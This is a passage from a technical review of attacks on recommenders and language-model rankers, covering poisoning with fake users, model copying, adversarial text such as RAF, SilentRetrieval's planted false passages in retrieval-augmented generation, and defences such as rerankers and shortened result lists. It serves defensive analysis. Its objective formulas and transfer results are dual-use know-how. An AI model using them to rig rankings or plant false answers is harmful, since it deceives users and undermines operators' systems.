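| | Least popular 20% | 0.000 / 0.017 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.160 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.004 |
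| Beauty | Most popular 20% | 0.261 / 0.650 / 0.425 | 0.246 / 0.825 / 0.477 | 0.260 / 0.521 / 0.364 |
| | Middle 60% | 0.023 / 0.106 / 0.217 | 0.030 / 0.556 / 0.309 | 0.027 / 0.105 / 0.135 |
| | Least popular 20% | 0.002 / 0.001 / 0.086 | 0.009 / 0.557 / 0.235 | 0.002 / 0.010 / 0.036 |

Pollution worked best on MovieLens, where it raised popular films from about 0.2 to above 0.96 and even the least popular ones to 0.7 or more. On Steam, it barely changed the results for the least popular games with NARM and BERT4Rec. This difference may be partly because the attack added ten items to each MovieLens history but only two to histories in the other datasets.

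These scores again come from the easier test, which ranks the promoted item against 100 random others. This hardly matters on MovieLens, because a film can average 0.98 only if it is at or near the top of the full catalogue for most users. On Beauty, an item that comes second among the 101 will typically have more than 500 of the other 54,541 products above it, so a product that scores 0.65 might not be shown to any user.

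Poisoning had little effect on MovieLens and Steam, except for popular films with SASRec, but a much larger effect on Beauty. The average Beauty product has about six recorded interactions, compared with nearly 300 per item in the other two datasets, so a modest number of fake interactions probably outweighs the real ones. For NARM and BERT4Rec on Beauty, poisoning promoted less popular products better than pollution did. For an operator with a large catalogue and little data per item, fake users are probably a greater threat than the MovieLens results suggest.

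### Whether a closer copy helps

Yue and colleagues repeated the pollution attack using the target ranker's own weights instead of the copy's. With NARM, the attack designed on the copy was 94.8% as effective as the attack designed on the target for MovieLens, 66.2% as effective for Steam and 55.6% as effective for Beauty.

Agreement with the target explains only part of this. The autoregressive NARM copies agreed with their targets almost as closely on Steam as on MovieLens, but the attack lost far more of its effect on Steam. Some targets are also easier to attack than others. Averaged over Steam and Beauty, pollution raised the promoted item's score from 0.071 to 0.571 with SASRec but only from 0.068 to 0.286 with NARM, although the SASRec copies agreed slightly less with their targets.

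Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether a closer copy helps the attack, by improving the copy while keeping the attack the same. On MovieLens with BERT4Rec, their new extraction loss raised the pollution attack's success rate only slightly, from 0.817 to 0.837. In their extraction results for the same model, agreement@10 rose from 0.581 to 0.631.

They also report success rates of 0.93 to 0.98 "in black-box scenarios". They seem to use "black-box" as Yue and colleagues do, for attacks designed on the target ranker itself. If so, the figures of 0.82 to 0.90 from their component tests are a better guide to what an attacker with a copy could achieve.

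The evidence is mixed on whether a better copy makes poisoning more effective. Yue and colleagues found that fake users designed using the copy worked about as well as those designed using the target, and concluded that the method of generating them might be what limited the attack. Wang and colleagues found that poisoning worked better as the copy improved. They took two existing attacks, replaced the surrogate in each with SASRec copies made by different extraction methods, and attacked a SASRec target. The copy made with Sim4Rec worked best among the data-free copies. In one attack, LOKI, it worked about as well as the original surrogate, which had been trained on the target's real training data.

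Both results could be true if poisoning requires a reasonably accurate copy but works little better with a very accurate one. Wang and colleagues' comparison included some very poor copies, such as those trained on random histories. Defences that make copies only somewhat less accurate may therefore do little to stop poisoning.

A crude attack may not need a copy. In *Potent but Stealthy*, Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) compared several attacks that change the training data, including one that mixes the promoted item with popular ones. On MovieLens-1M and the larger MovieLens-20M, this crude attack put the promoted item into more users' top tens than a gradient attack they credit to Yue and colleagues, with both NARM and BERT4Rec. With BERT4Rec on MovieLens-20M, the crude attack reached 24.3% of users' top tens and the gradient attack reached 14.0%. On the sparser Beauty data, the crude attack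 reached fewer than 1%.

### Promoting unpopular items

A seller has more reason to promote a product that few people see than one that already sells well. Yue and colleagues say poisoning suits this purpose because it raised the scores of their least popular items by more than 1,000%, compared with 30.8% for the most popular. The increase for the least popular items is so large mainly because their scores started close to zero. On Steam, the scores of the least popular games rose from 0.000 to 0.004.

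Su and colleagues' CREAT, one of two later attacks that did better, replaces items in real users' histories with the promoted item, up to two per history on MovieLens and one on Beauty. A small model learns which positions to replace. Training rewards the model for placing the promoted item among dissimilar items and for varying those surroundings, so that the retrained ranker connects the promoted item with many different tastes. It also penalises changes that make a history look different from the original.

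Su and colleagues call this profile pollution, but it takes effect only after retraining, so the attacker needs both write access and an operator who trains on the altered data. They also gave the attacker the target ranker's own weights, assuming that a good copy would work almost as well.

CREAT's results appear to come from ranking the promoted item against the whole catalogue, which makes them harder to achieve than Yue and colleagues'. CREAT put an unpopular item into the top ten recommendations for 4.5% of users with NARM on MovieLens-1M, and for 20.0% with BERT4Rec on Beauty. Two older gradient attacks never exceeded 0.4% for unpopular items on any dataset.

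Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, used fake users instead. (They are not the LLM4MEA team.) Their attack, DDSP, starts from a surrogate trained on 10% of the real histories, not from a copy. Most earlier attacks try to push the promoted item above everything a user likes, which also pushes those preferred items away. DDSP instead minimises:

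sum over users and their top items of (score of the top item − score of the promoted item)²

This raises the promoted item to the level of the user's favourites without having to lower them. The fake histories also contain a wider variety of items, so the promoted item appears alongside more of the catalogue.

In an attack on SASRec with one fake user for every 100 real ones, DDSP raised the share of users with an unpopular item in their top ten from 0.01% to 4.3% on the Amazon Beauty dataset. Fake users with random histories left that share at 0.01%, and pairing the item with popular products raised it to only 0.03%. DDSP reached 5.9% on Amazon's sports dataset and 4.7% on its toys dataset.

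These results allow a rough estimate of how many real users an attacker reaches per fake account or altered history. On Beauty, 224 fake users would put the item in front of about 960 real users, or about four per fake account. CREAT altered 10% of real histories, so for unpopular items it reached between 0.1 and two users per altered history. The comparison is loose because the target models and the attackers' knowledge differed, but it suggests that creating fake accounts may reach a large audience more efficiently than breaking into real ones.

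### How natural the histories look

Most of these papers claim that their histories are hard to detect. None of them reports running a detector of fake or altered profiles.

Zhang and colleagues try to make added items look natural by combining two scores:

total = w₁ × (match with the gradient) + w₂ × (how often people choose the item together with the promoted one)

The second score needs historical data on which items people choose together. An attacker who has only the target ranker's lists would have to estimate it, so the attack is not data-free, although the extraction before it is. On its own, this step barely changed the attack's success with BERT4Rec on MovieLens, from 0.817 to 0.819.

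In their abstract, they claim a better "evasion rate", but they support this by comparing two added sequences for one MovieLens user. They criticise Yue and colleagues' sequence for including the promoted film, *Montana*, three times in 11 entries. Their own includes *Montana* and two other films twice each, and has eight different titles to the older sequence's nine. On a service where people rate each film once, a check for duplicates would flag both sequences.

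Yue and colleagues' poisoned histories have a more obvious pattern, with a promoted item in every other position. They acknowledge this and suggest mixing in normal-looking items, but don't report testing how much that would weaken the attack. The attack also deliberately places items between the promoted ones that are unlikely to appear with them. An operator could use their own ranker to calculate how likely each step in a history is, and look for accounts with many improbable steps.

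Su and colleagues plotted original and altered histories in two dimensions. The histories altered by CREAT overlapped with the originals, while those altered by cruder attacks were separate from them. This is weak evidence that CREAT is hard to detect, since a detector can use differences that disappear in a two-dimensional plot. They also tested the attacks on a recommender adversarially trained against profile pollution, and CREAT lost a smaller share of its effect than the others did.

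Another argument that the attack is stealthy is that it barely changes the recommender's accuracy. In the DDSP tests on Beauty, SASRec's hit ratio at ten fell from 0.0770 to 0.0732. But it fell to 0.0730 when the fake users had random histories, which promoted nothing. Small drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence of whether an attack is working. Of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared, an operator watching accuracy would probably have noticed only the one that halved the hit ratio of CL4SRec, a variant of SASRec, on the same data.

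### How realistic the assumptions are

Write access to other people's histories is the hardest requirement to judge. Yue and colleagues assume the attacker has it and do not study how to get it. They cite Xing, Meng and colleagues, who inserted views into user histories on sites including YouTube, Amazon and Google Search in 2013. That result does not show how easy it would be to do the same on today's platforms. Scale is a further obstacle, because CREAT's budget of 10% of users means altering the histories of 604 people on MovieLens-1M and 10 million on a service with 100 million users.

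The pollution tests also measure the effect immediately after the added items. Sequential recommenders give recent activity a lot of weight, so the effect probably fades as the user clicks on other things, though none of these studies measured how quickly. A polluted profile may therefore be most useful for a short campaign or for targeting particular people.

Retraining is a safer assumption, since a recommender has to learn from new activity to keep up with new products and changing tastes. It is less certain that the operator will train on all the fake data. The experiments add every fake user to the training set with the same weight as real users. An operator could leave out new accounts for a few weeks, or give less weight to accounts that have never bought anything. Either would make poisoning slower and more expensive, though leaving out new accounts would also delay learning from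 real newcomers.

The usual budget of fake accounts is 1% of a platform's users, which means a million accounts on a service with 100 million. Su and colleagues consider this impractical in many real settings. A small shop is more exposed, since a few hundred accounts could make up 1% of its users.

An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose a shop has 10,000 real users and 100 fake ones, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes but also flags 2% of real users. It flags 90 fake accounts and 200 real ones. Suspending all 290 would lock out more real users than fake ones, but leaving them out of the training data would remove only 2% of the real histories and cut the fake share from about 1% to 0.1%. Operators can therefore use a stricter filter for training data than for suspending accounts. In the DDSP tests, success rose as the share of fake users went from 1% to 3%, so removing some of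 them should weaken the attack. Zhao and colleagues tested nothing below 1%, so it is unclear how well the attack would work at 0.1%.

The promoted item may be easier to find than the fake users. The least popular Beauty products in the DDSP data have as few as five interactions. If all 224 fake users chose one of them once, its total would rise to 229, even if each user's history looked natural. A product that is really popular can rise just as fast, so the operator would need to check which users caused the increase before leaving those interactions out of the next training run. An attacker who knew about this check could spread the activity over several months, but would have to keep the accounts running and wait longer for the result.

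## Attacks that use a ready-made model instead of a copy

A ready-made model is of little use against a sequential recommender, because public models contain no information about what a platform's item numbers refer to. But many search engines and shopping assistants now rank text with language models or embedding models (which turn text into vectors), and these often resemble models that anyone can download. An attacker can design a text on a public model, without querying the target ranker, and hope that it also works on the target. IDEM worked this way to some extent, since it kept much of its success with a surrogate built without querying MiniLM.

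### From one language model to another

Some systems give a language model a query and a short list of products, and the model writes out the list in order. Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, attacked such rankers with a method called RAF (Rank Anything First). RAF adds a short text to the end of the promoted product's description, one token at a time. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens for each position, then scores each of them with:

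combined loss = 40 × ranking loss + w × readability loss

w = 2 × (1 − H/H_max)

The ranking loss falls as the model becomes more likely to output the product's name first. The readability loss falls as the token becomes a more natural continuation of the text. H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which measures how uncertain the prediction is, and H_max is the highest possible entropy. If H is a tenth of the maximum, the next token is nearly certain, and w is 1.8. If H is eight-tenths of the maximum, w is 0.4, so RAF can choose a token more for its effect on the ranking.

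Xing and colleagues designed 30-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B and gave them to other models ranking the same cameras. They also designed texts directly on each open model. The table shows the product's average rank, so a lower number is better for the attacker. StealthRank is an earlier method.

| Model doing the ranking | RAF, designed on Llama | RAF, designed on the model itself | StealthRank, designed on Llama |
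|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.37 | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 2.54 | 5.78 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 3.82 | 6.71 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | – | 5.95 |

RAF's texts transferred well among the open models. Designing the texts on the target model gave the attacker a clear advantage only when the target was Mistral. On Vicuna, texts designed on Llama did better than texts designed on Vicuna itself.

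RAF failed on GPT-5.1. Xing and colleagues put the average rank without any attack at 5.5, the middle of a list of ten, and products with RAF's text ranked slightly worse than that. They call the attack partly effective on GPT-5.1 because it beat StealthRank, but StealthRank was also worse than no attack. They don't claim that RAF works reliably on closed models. In a separate test on Llama, fluent text written without the ranking loss gave an average rank of 5.81, about the same as RAF's text gave on GPT-5.1.

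It is unclear why the attack failed on GPT-5.1, which is much larger than the open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and was trained differently. Xing and colleagues didn't try a larger open model as the surrogate, so this one test doesn't show that closed models are safe.

RAF also sometimes gave unrelated products nearly the same text, such as "stainless steel body". An operator could look for phrases that suddenly appear in many listings, even if each listing reads naturally.

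### From one embedding model to another

The published results for dense retrievers are worse news for operators. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, attacked retrieval-augmented generation, where the attacker wants the system to retrieve a passage containing a false answer and then repeat that answer. The attack has three steps:

1. It takes the passage that ranks first for the chosen query.
2. It changes words in the passage, up to three at a time, to keep it close to the query.
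3. A language model writes a sentence that states the false answer in the passage's own style, and the attack adds it to the end.

In the second step, it looks for the changes that maximise:

similarity to the query − 0.1 × max(0, perplexity − 50)

A passage with a perplexity of 45 therefore gets no penalty, while one at 60 loses 1 point. The attack also rejects any final candidate with a perplexity above 50.

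Qian used Contriever, a public retriever, to design the passages, then planted them in collections indexed by five other models. The tests used 3,452 queries and 361,000 passages.

| Retriever | Planted passage in the top ten | System endorsed the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever (the surrogate) | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| DPR | 72.8% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 39.8% |
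| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five targets | 64.7% | 39.3% |

Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would have given limited protection, because even the most resistant retriever ranked more than half of the planted passages in its top ten.

Some of this success comes from the starting passage, not the surrogate. When Qian skipped the word changes and only added the false sentence, 38.2% of passages still reached Contriever's top ten. Qian reports no such control for the other five retrievers. If their control results were the same, the surrogate would account for about 26 of the 64.7 points. The 38.2% is also surprisingly low, given that each passage started in first place and gained only one sentence on the same subject. Qian attributes this to the sentence shifting the vector of the whole passage. An operator who repeats this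 test should run the control on their own retriever.

On average, the transferred attack kept 76% of its effect on Contriever. Wei and colleagues' attack, designed on a trained copy of a retriever, kept more than 90% of the effect it had when designed on the original. The two attacks are too different to compare closely, but the gap suggests that copying a retriever still gives an attacker some advantage over using a ready-made model.

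### Rerankers and hybrid retrieval as defences

Qian also tested two changes to the search system. The first, hybrid retrieval, combines the dense retriever's results with BM25's, so a document has to score well on word matching as well as vector similarity. The second adds a reranker as a second stage. The percentages are for planted passages in the top ten.

| System | Standard attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
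|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever only | 84.6% | – |
| Hybrid retrieval | 79.2% | – |
| Dense retriever and reranker | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval and reranker | 67.3% | 71.6% |

The reranker in the table is a small MiniLM model, which added 120 milliseconds to each search. Larger rerankers cut the figure for the dense retriever from 73.2% to between 68% and 69%, but took 180 to 340 milliseconds.

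These tests used an attack designed on the same retriever it targeted, so they don't show how well the defences work against a transferred attack. Hybrid retrieval and the reranker together reduced the attack's success by about a fifth. If they reduced the transferred attack's success by the same proportion, about half of the planted passages would still reach the top ten.

Reranking was much more effective against Wei and colleagues' attack, where only about 6% of edited documents got through both stages. This is probably because rerankers score relevance. Most of Wei's edited documents had little to do with the query, whereas Qian's passages start as the best match for it and are still relevant with one false sentence in them.

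The adaptive attacker in the last column adds the reranker's score to the objective. This recovered more than half of the loss caused by the reranker, but only a quarter of the loss caused by the two defences together. It also raised the time per passage from 15 minutes to between 42 and 51. The attacker used a reranker from the same public family as the defender's. A reranker trained on private data would presumably be harder to adapt to, and an attacker might have to copy it first.

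A system that writes answers can also limit the damage after retrieval. Qian had the language model answer from each passage separately and then took a majority vote. With five passages, this cut endorsement of the false answer from 57.5% to 38.2%. Adding hybrid retrieval and the reranker reduced it to 25.6%, but responses took six times as long as they originally did.

### Hiding a document without knowing the query

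RAF and SilentRetrieval both require the attacker to know the query in advance. The attacker in *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) doesn't know the query, the retriever or the other documents, and can only add a few tokens to a page, as a Wikipedia editor or forum commenter could.

The attack aims to hide a page. A language model first writes several queries that the page might answer. The method then alternates between changing the tokens added to the page, to make it less similar to the query it currently matches best, and changing the queries, to make them more similar to the page. This should make the page less similar to queries across its whole subject, including ones the attacker didn't think of. The attack runs entirely on a public model, Qwen1.5-4B, and takes about 23 seconds per page.

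Li and colleagues added ten tokens to each relevant document in four collections and tested seven retrievers. They measured recall@50, the share of relevant documents that reach the top 50. Recall fell most, from 0.442 to 0.375, for Qwen1.5-7B, a larger model from the surrogate's family. It fell from 0.396 to 0.354 for E5-Mistral, by 0.011 to 0.026 for four others, and only from 0.333 to 0.329 for Qwen3-Embedding. The attack therefore transfers to other retrievers, but most of them still found most of the relevant documents they had found before.

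They also ran a version of PRADA with much more access. It had the real query, could query the target ranker, and used 10% of the data to train its surrogate to match the target. Even so, it only lowered Qwen1.5-7B's recall@50 to 0.425. This shows that a better method can matter more than better access, but not that copying is useless, since the two attacks also select words differently.

The method is far weaker at promotion. Li and colleagues picked a random document, treated it as the right answer to every query in one collection, and reversed the attack. Recall@50 rose from 0.00227 to 0.00601, so the document still almost never appeared in the top 50. They don't expect the method to lift a document above others on the same subject.

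Li and colleagues used a simpler approach that promoted documents by accident. They gave a language model the real query and asked it for text that would make the document harder to find. The text instead raised Qwen1.5-7B's recall@50 from 0.442 to 0.494, probably because it stayed on topic. This fits with IDEM, which also succeeded by using ordinary sentences that link a document to a query.

Rerankers do little against attacks that hide a document, because they only receive documents that the first stage has retrieved. Hybrid retrieval might do better, since adding ten tokens hardly changes a BM25 score, but Li and colleagues' reranker tests don't include it.

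### Imitating generative search engines

Generative search engines answer a question in prose and cite some of the pages they retrieve. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of trying to get pages cited in those answers. Testing every draft on a live engine is slow and expensive, so practitioners want a model that predicts what the engine will cite. They can use a ready-made model or train one to imitate the engine.

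Bajemon and Rochet (2026) compared the two in *Predicting What Answer Engines Cite*. They gave ten engines the same five sources for each query and measured how much of the answer drew on each source. They then used Spearman's rank correlation to check how well other models predicted the resulting order of the sources. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 on average for a random order, and 0.9 for a list of five that is correct except for two swapped neighbours.

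| Predictor | Correlation with the engines' citations |
|---|---|
| Order of the sources in the prompt | 0.131 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-4B, ready-made | 0.452 |
| The same model, trained on other models' predictions | 0.542 |
| The same model, trained on real citations | 0.541 |
| The same model, trained on both | 0.562 |
| Two open models with 27 billion parameters, ready-made | 0.575 and 0.578 |
| What the other engines cited for the same query | 0.704 |

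Training on the engines' real citations improved the small model by about nine points. But training it on the predictions of two ready-made models worked just as well, and the two larger open models did at least as well with no training on citations. The differences between the trained 4B models and the 27B models could be due to chance. On this evidence, someone with a good open model gains little by collecting an engine's answers.

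The test was a modest attempt at imitation, however, because each model trained on real citations saw only about 183 queries and learned from all ten engines together instead of copying one. The engines agreed with each other more closely than any model predicted them, so there is room for a better imitator. Their agreement was still 0.689 when Bajemon and Rochet left out engines from the same vendor, which gives an attacker the option of practising on one company's engine and then publishing for another's.

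They work for a GEO company, though they have released their data and code. They also measured only how well each model predicts citations of existing pages, and a model can do that well but still predict poorly which edits will help.

In *AgenticGEO*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, which they call a critic, to predict how much each of many rewriting strategies would raise a page's share of the answer. They trained it with a regression loss and the same pairwise cross-entropy that Liu and colleagues used to copy MiniLM, giving more weight to the best strategies. The critic then chooses up to three rewrites for each page.

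Yuan and colleagues' method raised the share of rewritten pages from 20.2% to 25.5% on one engine and from 19.2% to 24.5% on another. With five sources, an equal share is 20%. The best earlier method, AutoGEO, reached 23.7% and 22.8%. AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), rewrites pages using rules drawn from an engine's preferences. Yuan and colleagues' method needed little feedback from the engine, reaching 98.1% of its best result with 700 scored answers.

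The "black-box" engines in this study were Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, open models that the researchers ran themselves. The study also didn't test an untrained model as the critic, so it doesn't show how much the imitation helped.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, come closer to that comparison. They tried to move products up the recommendations of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. In one version of their method, CORE, they put a few of the target's ranked lists in Llama-3.1-8B's prompt so that it would imitate the target, then used Llama's gradients to design a text. This did about as well as an older attack designed on plain Llama-3.1-8B without any of the target's lists. The methods differ in other ways too, but the lists seem to have added little.

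CORE's headline result, ranking a product first 80.3% of the time, comes from versions of the attack that use no surrogate. These add draft text to the product's description, get a new ranking from the target model, and revise the draft until the ranking is close to the desired one. The promoted product always started last in a list of ten supplied by the researchers, so the figure doesn't measure whether a real search would have found the product.

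### Accepted optimisation and deception

Both honest publishers and manipulators can use these surrogates. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) separates "white-hat" methods, which improve content in cooperation with the engine, from "black-hat" methods, which insert malicious content to exploit the model. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, turns this distinction into four tests for acceptable optimisation: it keeps the facts true, uses evidence that readers can verify, contains no hidden instructions to the model, and is open about its commercial purpose without inventing faults in competitors.

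Fluent text can fail these tests. In one of Xing and colleagues' examples, RAF raised a book to first place by generating a claim that the book had won the Pulitzer Prize. One version of CORE writes fake customer reviews that say the reviewer bought the product. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (2026), a language model keeps rewriting a web page until a recommender puts the business first, and it is allowed to make unsupported claims about rankings. A perplexity filter would miss such claims, so an operator would have to check them against other sources.

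Accepted methods have a weaker record. Martinez reports that in one large benchmark, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods. Rewriting can also make a page less likely to reach the engine at all. In *SAGEO Arena*'s tests, which include retrieval and reranking, optimising only the body text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 and cut final citations by 6%. Studies that give the engine a fixed set of sources, including those by Yuan and colleagues and by Bajemon and Rochet, can't detect this loss.

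### Which systems this exposes

Limiting queries or altering the returned lists can hinder only attackers who need the target ranker's answers. The attacks in this section differ in how much they rely on those answers.

| Attack | Knows the query | Knows the competing texts | Asks the target while designing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAF, transferred | Yes | Yes | No |
| SilentRetrieval, transferred | Yes | The top passage | No |
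| Li and colleagues' hiding attack | No | No | No |
| AgenticGEO | Yes | Yes | Yes, to train the critic |
| CORE, without a surrogate | Yes | Yes | Yes, after each revision |

Defences against extraction can't stop the first three. They may not stop CORE either if the target is a shopping assistant built on a commercial language model. Jin and colleagues sent their requests directly to the model companies' interfaces and supplied the product lists themselves. An attacker who knows which model a shop uses could do the same, and the shop would never see the trial runs. The results would apply to the shop only to the extent that its prompt and product data resemble the attacker's.

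The risk is greatest for systems that rank text with a public or widely shared model and let outsiders write some of that text. The evidence is strongest for dense retrievers and small open language models. It is weak for large closed models because RAF failed in its one direct test on such a model.

A recommender that works from item numbers is much less exposed to these attacks. It learns which products go together from its own users, so an attacker needs either its recommendations or some of its data to build a surrogate. Limiting what the recommender reveals is therefore still worthwhile. A recommender that uses a language model to process product titles is somewhere in between.

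Rankers trained on click logs should also be harder to attack with a ready-made model. Such a ranker may have learned that users prefer one of two similarly worded pages, and a public model lacks the click data that shows this preference. But none of the transfer studies here tested a ranker trained on a site's own clicks, so the size of this advantage is unknown. It also depends on how much weight the ranker gives to clicks, because an attacker can still target the part of the score that comes from the text.

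Many systems use a public embedding model for the first stage and a private reranker for the second. An attacker can prepare an attack on the first stage without sending a query, but may need to copy the reranker to get past the second. Protecting the reranker from extraction therefore helps, but the first stage needs defences that examine the documents.

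## Limiting or altering the lists a ranker returns

A recommender that works from item numbers can be copied only through its lists, so an operator can make copying harder by changing those lists. The simplest change is to return fewer items. The operator can also add some wrong items, which makes some recommendations worse, or retrain the ranker so that its lists mislead any model trained on them. Retraining also takes computing time and tuning. Honest users see the same lists as attackers, so these changes make the service worse for them too.

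### Returning fewer items

In their LLM4MEA work, Zhao and colleagues copied a NARM recommender on the Beauty data using lists of 10 to 200 items. Longer lists made the copy more accurate and closer to the target. They recommend limiting list length, since few users look through long ones. They show the effect of each length only in a plot, and they tested only one model type on one dataset.

A short list probably weakens a copy in two ways. It provides fewer comparisons to learn from, since a list of ten has only nine pairs of adjacent items and a list of 100 has 99. It also gives an attacker who builds histories from the target's recommendations fewer items to choose from at each step, so the histories are likely to cover less of the catalogue. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

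An attacker can make up for short lists by requesting more of them. They would need 11 times as many lists of ten as lists of 100 to collect the same number of neighbour comparisons. For Yue and colleagues' attack on Beauty, that would mean 2.75 million lists instead of 250,000. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether extra requests restore the copy's quality. In search, Wei and colleagues got round a limit of ten documents by submitting each document as a new query.

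Operators can use their own logs to find out how much a limit would affect users. If 99% of clicks fall on the first 30 items, cutting a 100-item list to 30 would put at most 1% of clicks out of reach and reduce the number of item pairs in each list from 4,950 to 435. The limit has to cover everything a visitor can reach with one query or history. If users can load another page, or see new items by dismissing old ones, a shorter page only increases the number of requests needed to collect the same list.

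### Google's shorter results pages

In September 2025, Google stopped letting users get 100 results on one page by adding "num=100" to the web address of a search. Requests for 100 results then returned only ten. Google gave no notice of the change. On 12 September, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Tests Dropping 100 Search Results Parameter* (2025) reported that the parameter worked only about half the time, and later added that it had stopped working altogether. PPC Land's *How SISTRIX adjusted after Google removed the num=100 parameter* (2025) dates the change to the weekend of 13 and 14 September.

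SerpApi, a company that sells data scraped from search engines, had first noticed problems with the setting in early 2023 and saw Google ignore it in more searches from the start of 2025, according to its *Google experiments with restricting results per page*.

Google did not explain the change. A forum thread started by Rlilly (2025), *Num=100 and filter=0 gone*, quotes a Google spokesperson: "The use of this URL parameter is not something that we formally support." Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Impressions Drop Impact With Google Blocking Bots* (2025) also reports that Google confirmed this.

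Many people who work on search rankings believe that Google wanted to hinder scraping. Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter, Affecting SEO Tools*, published before the statement, describes one version of this belief, a community theory that scrapers had inflated websites' viewing figures. Google sued SerpApi in December 2025, and Halimah DeLaine Prado's *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* (2025) accuses the company of bypassing measures that protect copyrighted content in search results. The lawsuit shows that Google objects to scraping, but not that it shortened the pages for this reason. None of these sources mentions copying rankers.

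The change made deep results more expensive to collect, but they were still available. SISTRIX, a company that tracks websites' positions in search results, could at first record only the top ten. By the end of September, PPC Land reports, it was again recording 100 positions for its most important keywords and for those its customers track. For other keywords, it chose how many positions to record by weighing search volume and relevance against cost. It also stopped routinely collecting desktop results. SerpApi said its customers could still get 100 results page by page, at a higher price.

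Someone copying a search ranker would face the same choice. With ten results per page instead of 100, Chen and colleagues' large copy would take 20,511 requests instead of 6,837. An attacker who can automate requests would spend more and run a greater risk of being blocked.

Even a strict limit of ten results per query might not help much in search. An attacker making 20,511 requests could still collect the top ten results for 20,511 different queries. That gives about 923,000 pairs, a third of the number in Chen and colleagues' large copy, but spread over three times as many queries. None of the search experiments in the earlier sections compares short lists for many queries with longer lists for fewer queries, using the same number of requests. A wider range of queries may help the attacker more than longer lists.

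Shorter pages can also show an operator how much of the traffic was automated. Goodwin's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100* reports that 87.7% of the 319 sites analysed lost impressions (recorded appearances in Google's results). One explanation is that rank-tracking tools had been loading pages of 100 results, and each load counted as an impression for every site on the page. The timing fits, but the figures don't show how many of the lost impressions came from these tools.

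### Replacing items at random

Zhao and colleagues also tested adding noise by replacing 10% of the items in each list with items drawn at random from the catalogue. They then repeated three attacks on NARM with the Beauty data. Each cell gives the result with normal lists first and altered lists second.

| Histories used | Agreement@10 | Agreement@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.626 / 0.356 | 0.439 / 0.262 | 0.470 / 0.365 |
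| Autoregressive | 0.321 / 0.323 | 0.273 / 0.266 | 0.364 / 0.360 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 / 0.448 | 0.496 / 0.429 | 0.467 / 0.397 |

The replacements cut agreement@10 by 43% for the copy trained on random histories and by 30% for LLM4MEA's copy, but did not change it for the copy trained on autoregressive histories. LLM4MEA's copy was still closer to the target with the defence than the autoregressive copy was without it.

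Part of the fall could come from how Zhao and colleagues measured it. They don't say whether they compared the copies with the target's original lists or with the altered ones. Against altered lists, even a perfect copy would score about 0.9, because one item in ten would differ. That alone would lower LLM4MEA's score from 0.639 to about 0.575, so most of the fall to 0.448 must have another cause.

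One cause is that each random replacement spoils more than one comparison. In a list of 100 with ten random items, about 19 of the 99 pairs of neighbours include at least one of them. The copy also learns that the random items belong in the top 100. This could most distort what it learns about products the target rarely recommends, since many of their appearances in the lists will be false.

The autoregressive attack may have escaped harm because the defence also helped it. With one random item in every ten, the attacker would sometimes pick a product that the target would never have suggested, so the histories would cover more of the catalogue. Random items had helped LLM4MEA in the same way. If so, the benefit of wider coverage happened to cancel out the harm from false recommendations. The autoregressive copy may also have been too poor to get much worse.

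### What random items cost users

Zhao and colleagues describe the effect on users as slight but don't report measuring it. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate. If ten of 100 items are replaced, and every item is equally likely to be replaced, the one a user wants disappears one time in ten, and a hit ratio of 0.50 falls to about 0.45. One list in ten has a random product in first place, and about two-thirds of users will find at least one replacement in their top ten.

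The defence is a poor trade-off against an attacker who wants a working recommender. Users lost about 10% of their hits, while the copies lost 22% of their recall with random histories, 15% with LLM4MEA and 1% with autoregressive histories. An attacker using autoregressive histories therefore lost less than the users did. The defence looks better against an attacker who plans to manipulate the rankings, because that attacker needs the copy to agree with the target.

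Random items make more sense in the positions that people see, where shortening the list further would harm users too much, than in positions they rarely reach, such as 31 to 100. An operator could spare users by putting the random items only in those lower positions, but if users don't need those positions, it is simpler not to return them.

Replacing some results with random ones suits recommenders that return item numbers better than search engines, because an attacker can read the passages in a search result and notice one that doesn't belong, such as a passage about volcanoes in a list about income tax. Even with a recommender, if the replacements change each time, an attacker could try to average out the noise by repeating requests.

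### Why defences for classifiers don't carry over

Random replacement does not favour the wrong items that would harm a copy most. Defences for classifiers have long been more selective. A classifier that computes probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox could return 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 instead. A customer who wants only the label still gets "cat", but a copy trained on the altered probabilities learns that the picture looks more like a fox than a dog.

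Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, describe several defences that alter the probabilities a model returns. One changes the function that produces the probabilities, and another chooses probabilities that push the copy's training in the wrong direction. They argue that these methods don't work for recommenders, because a ranked list contains no probabilities to adjust. The operator can change only the items and their order, and users see both.

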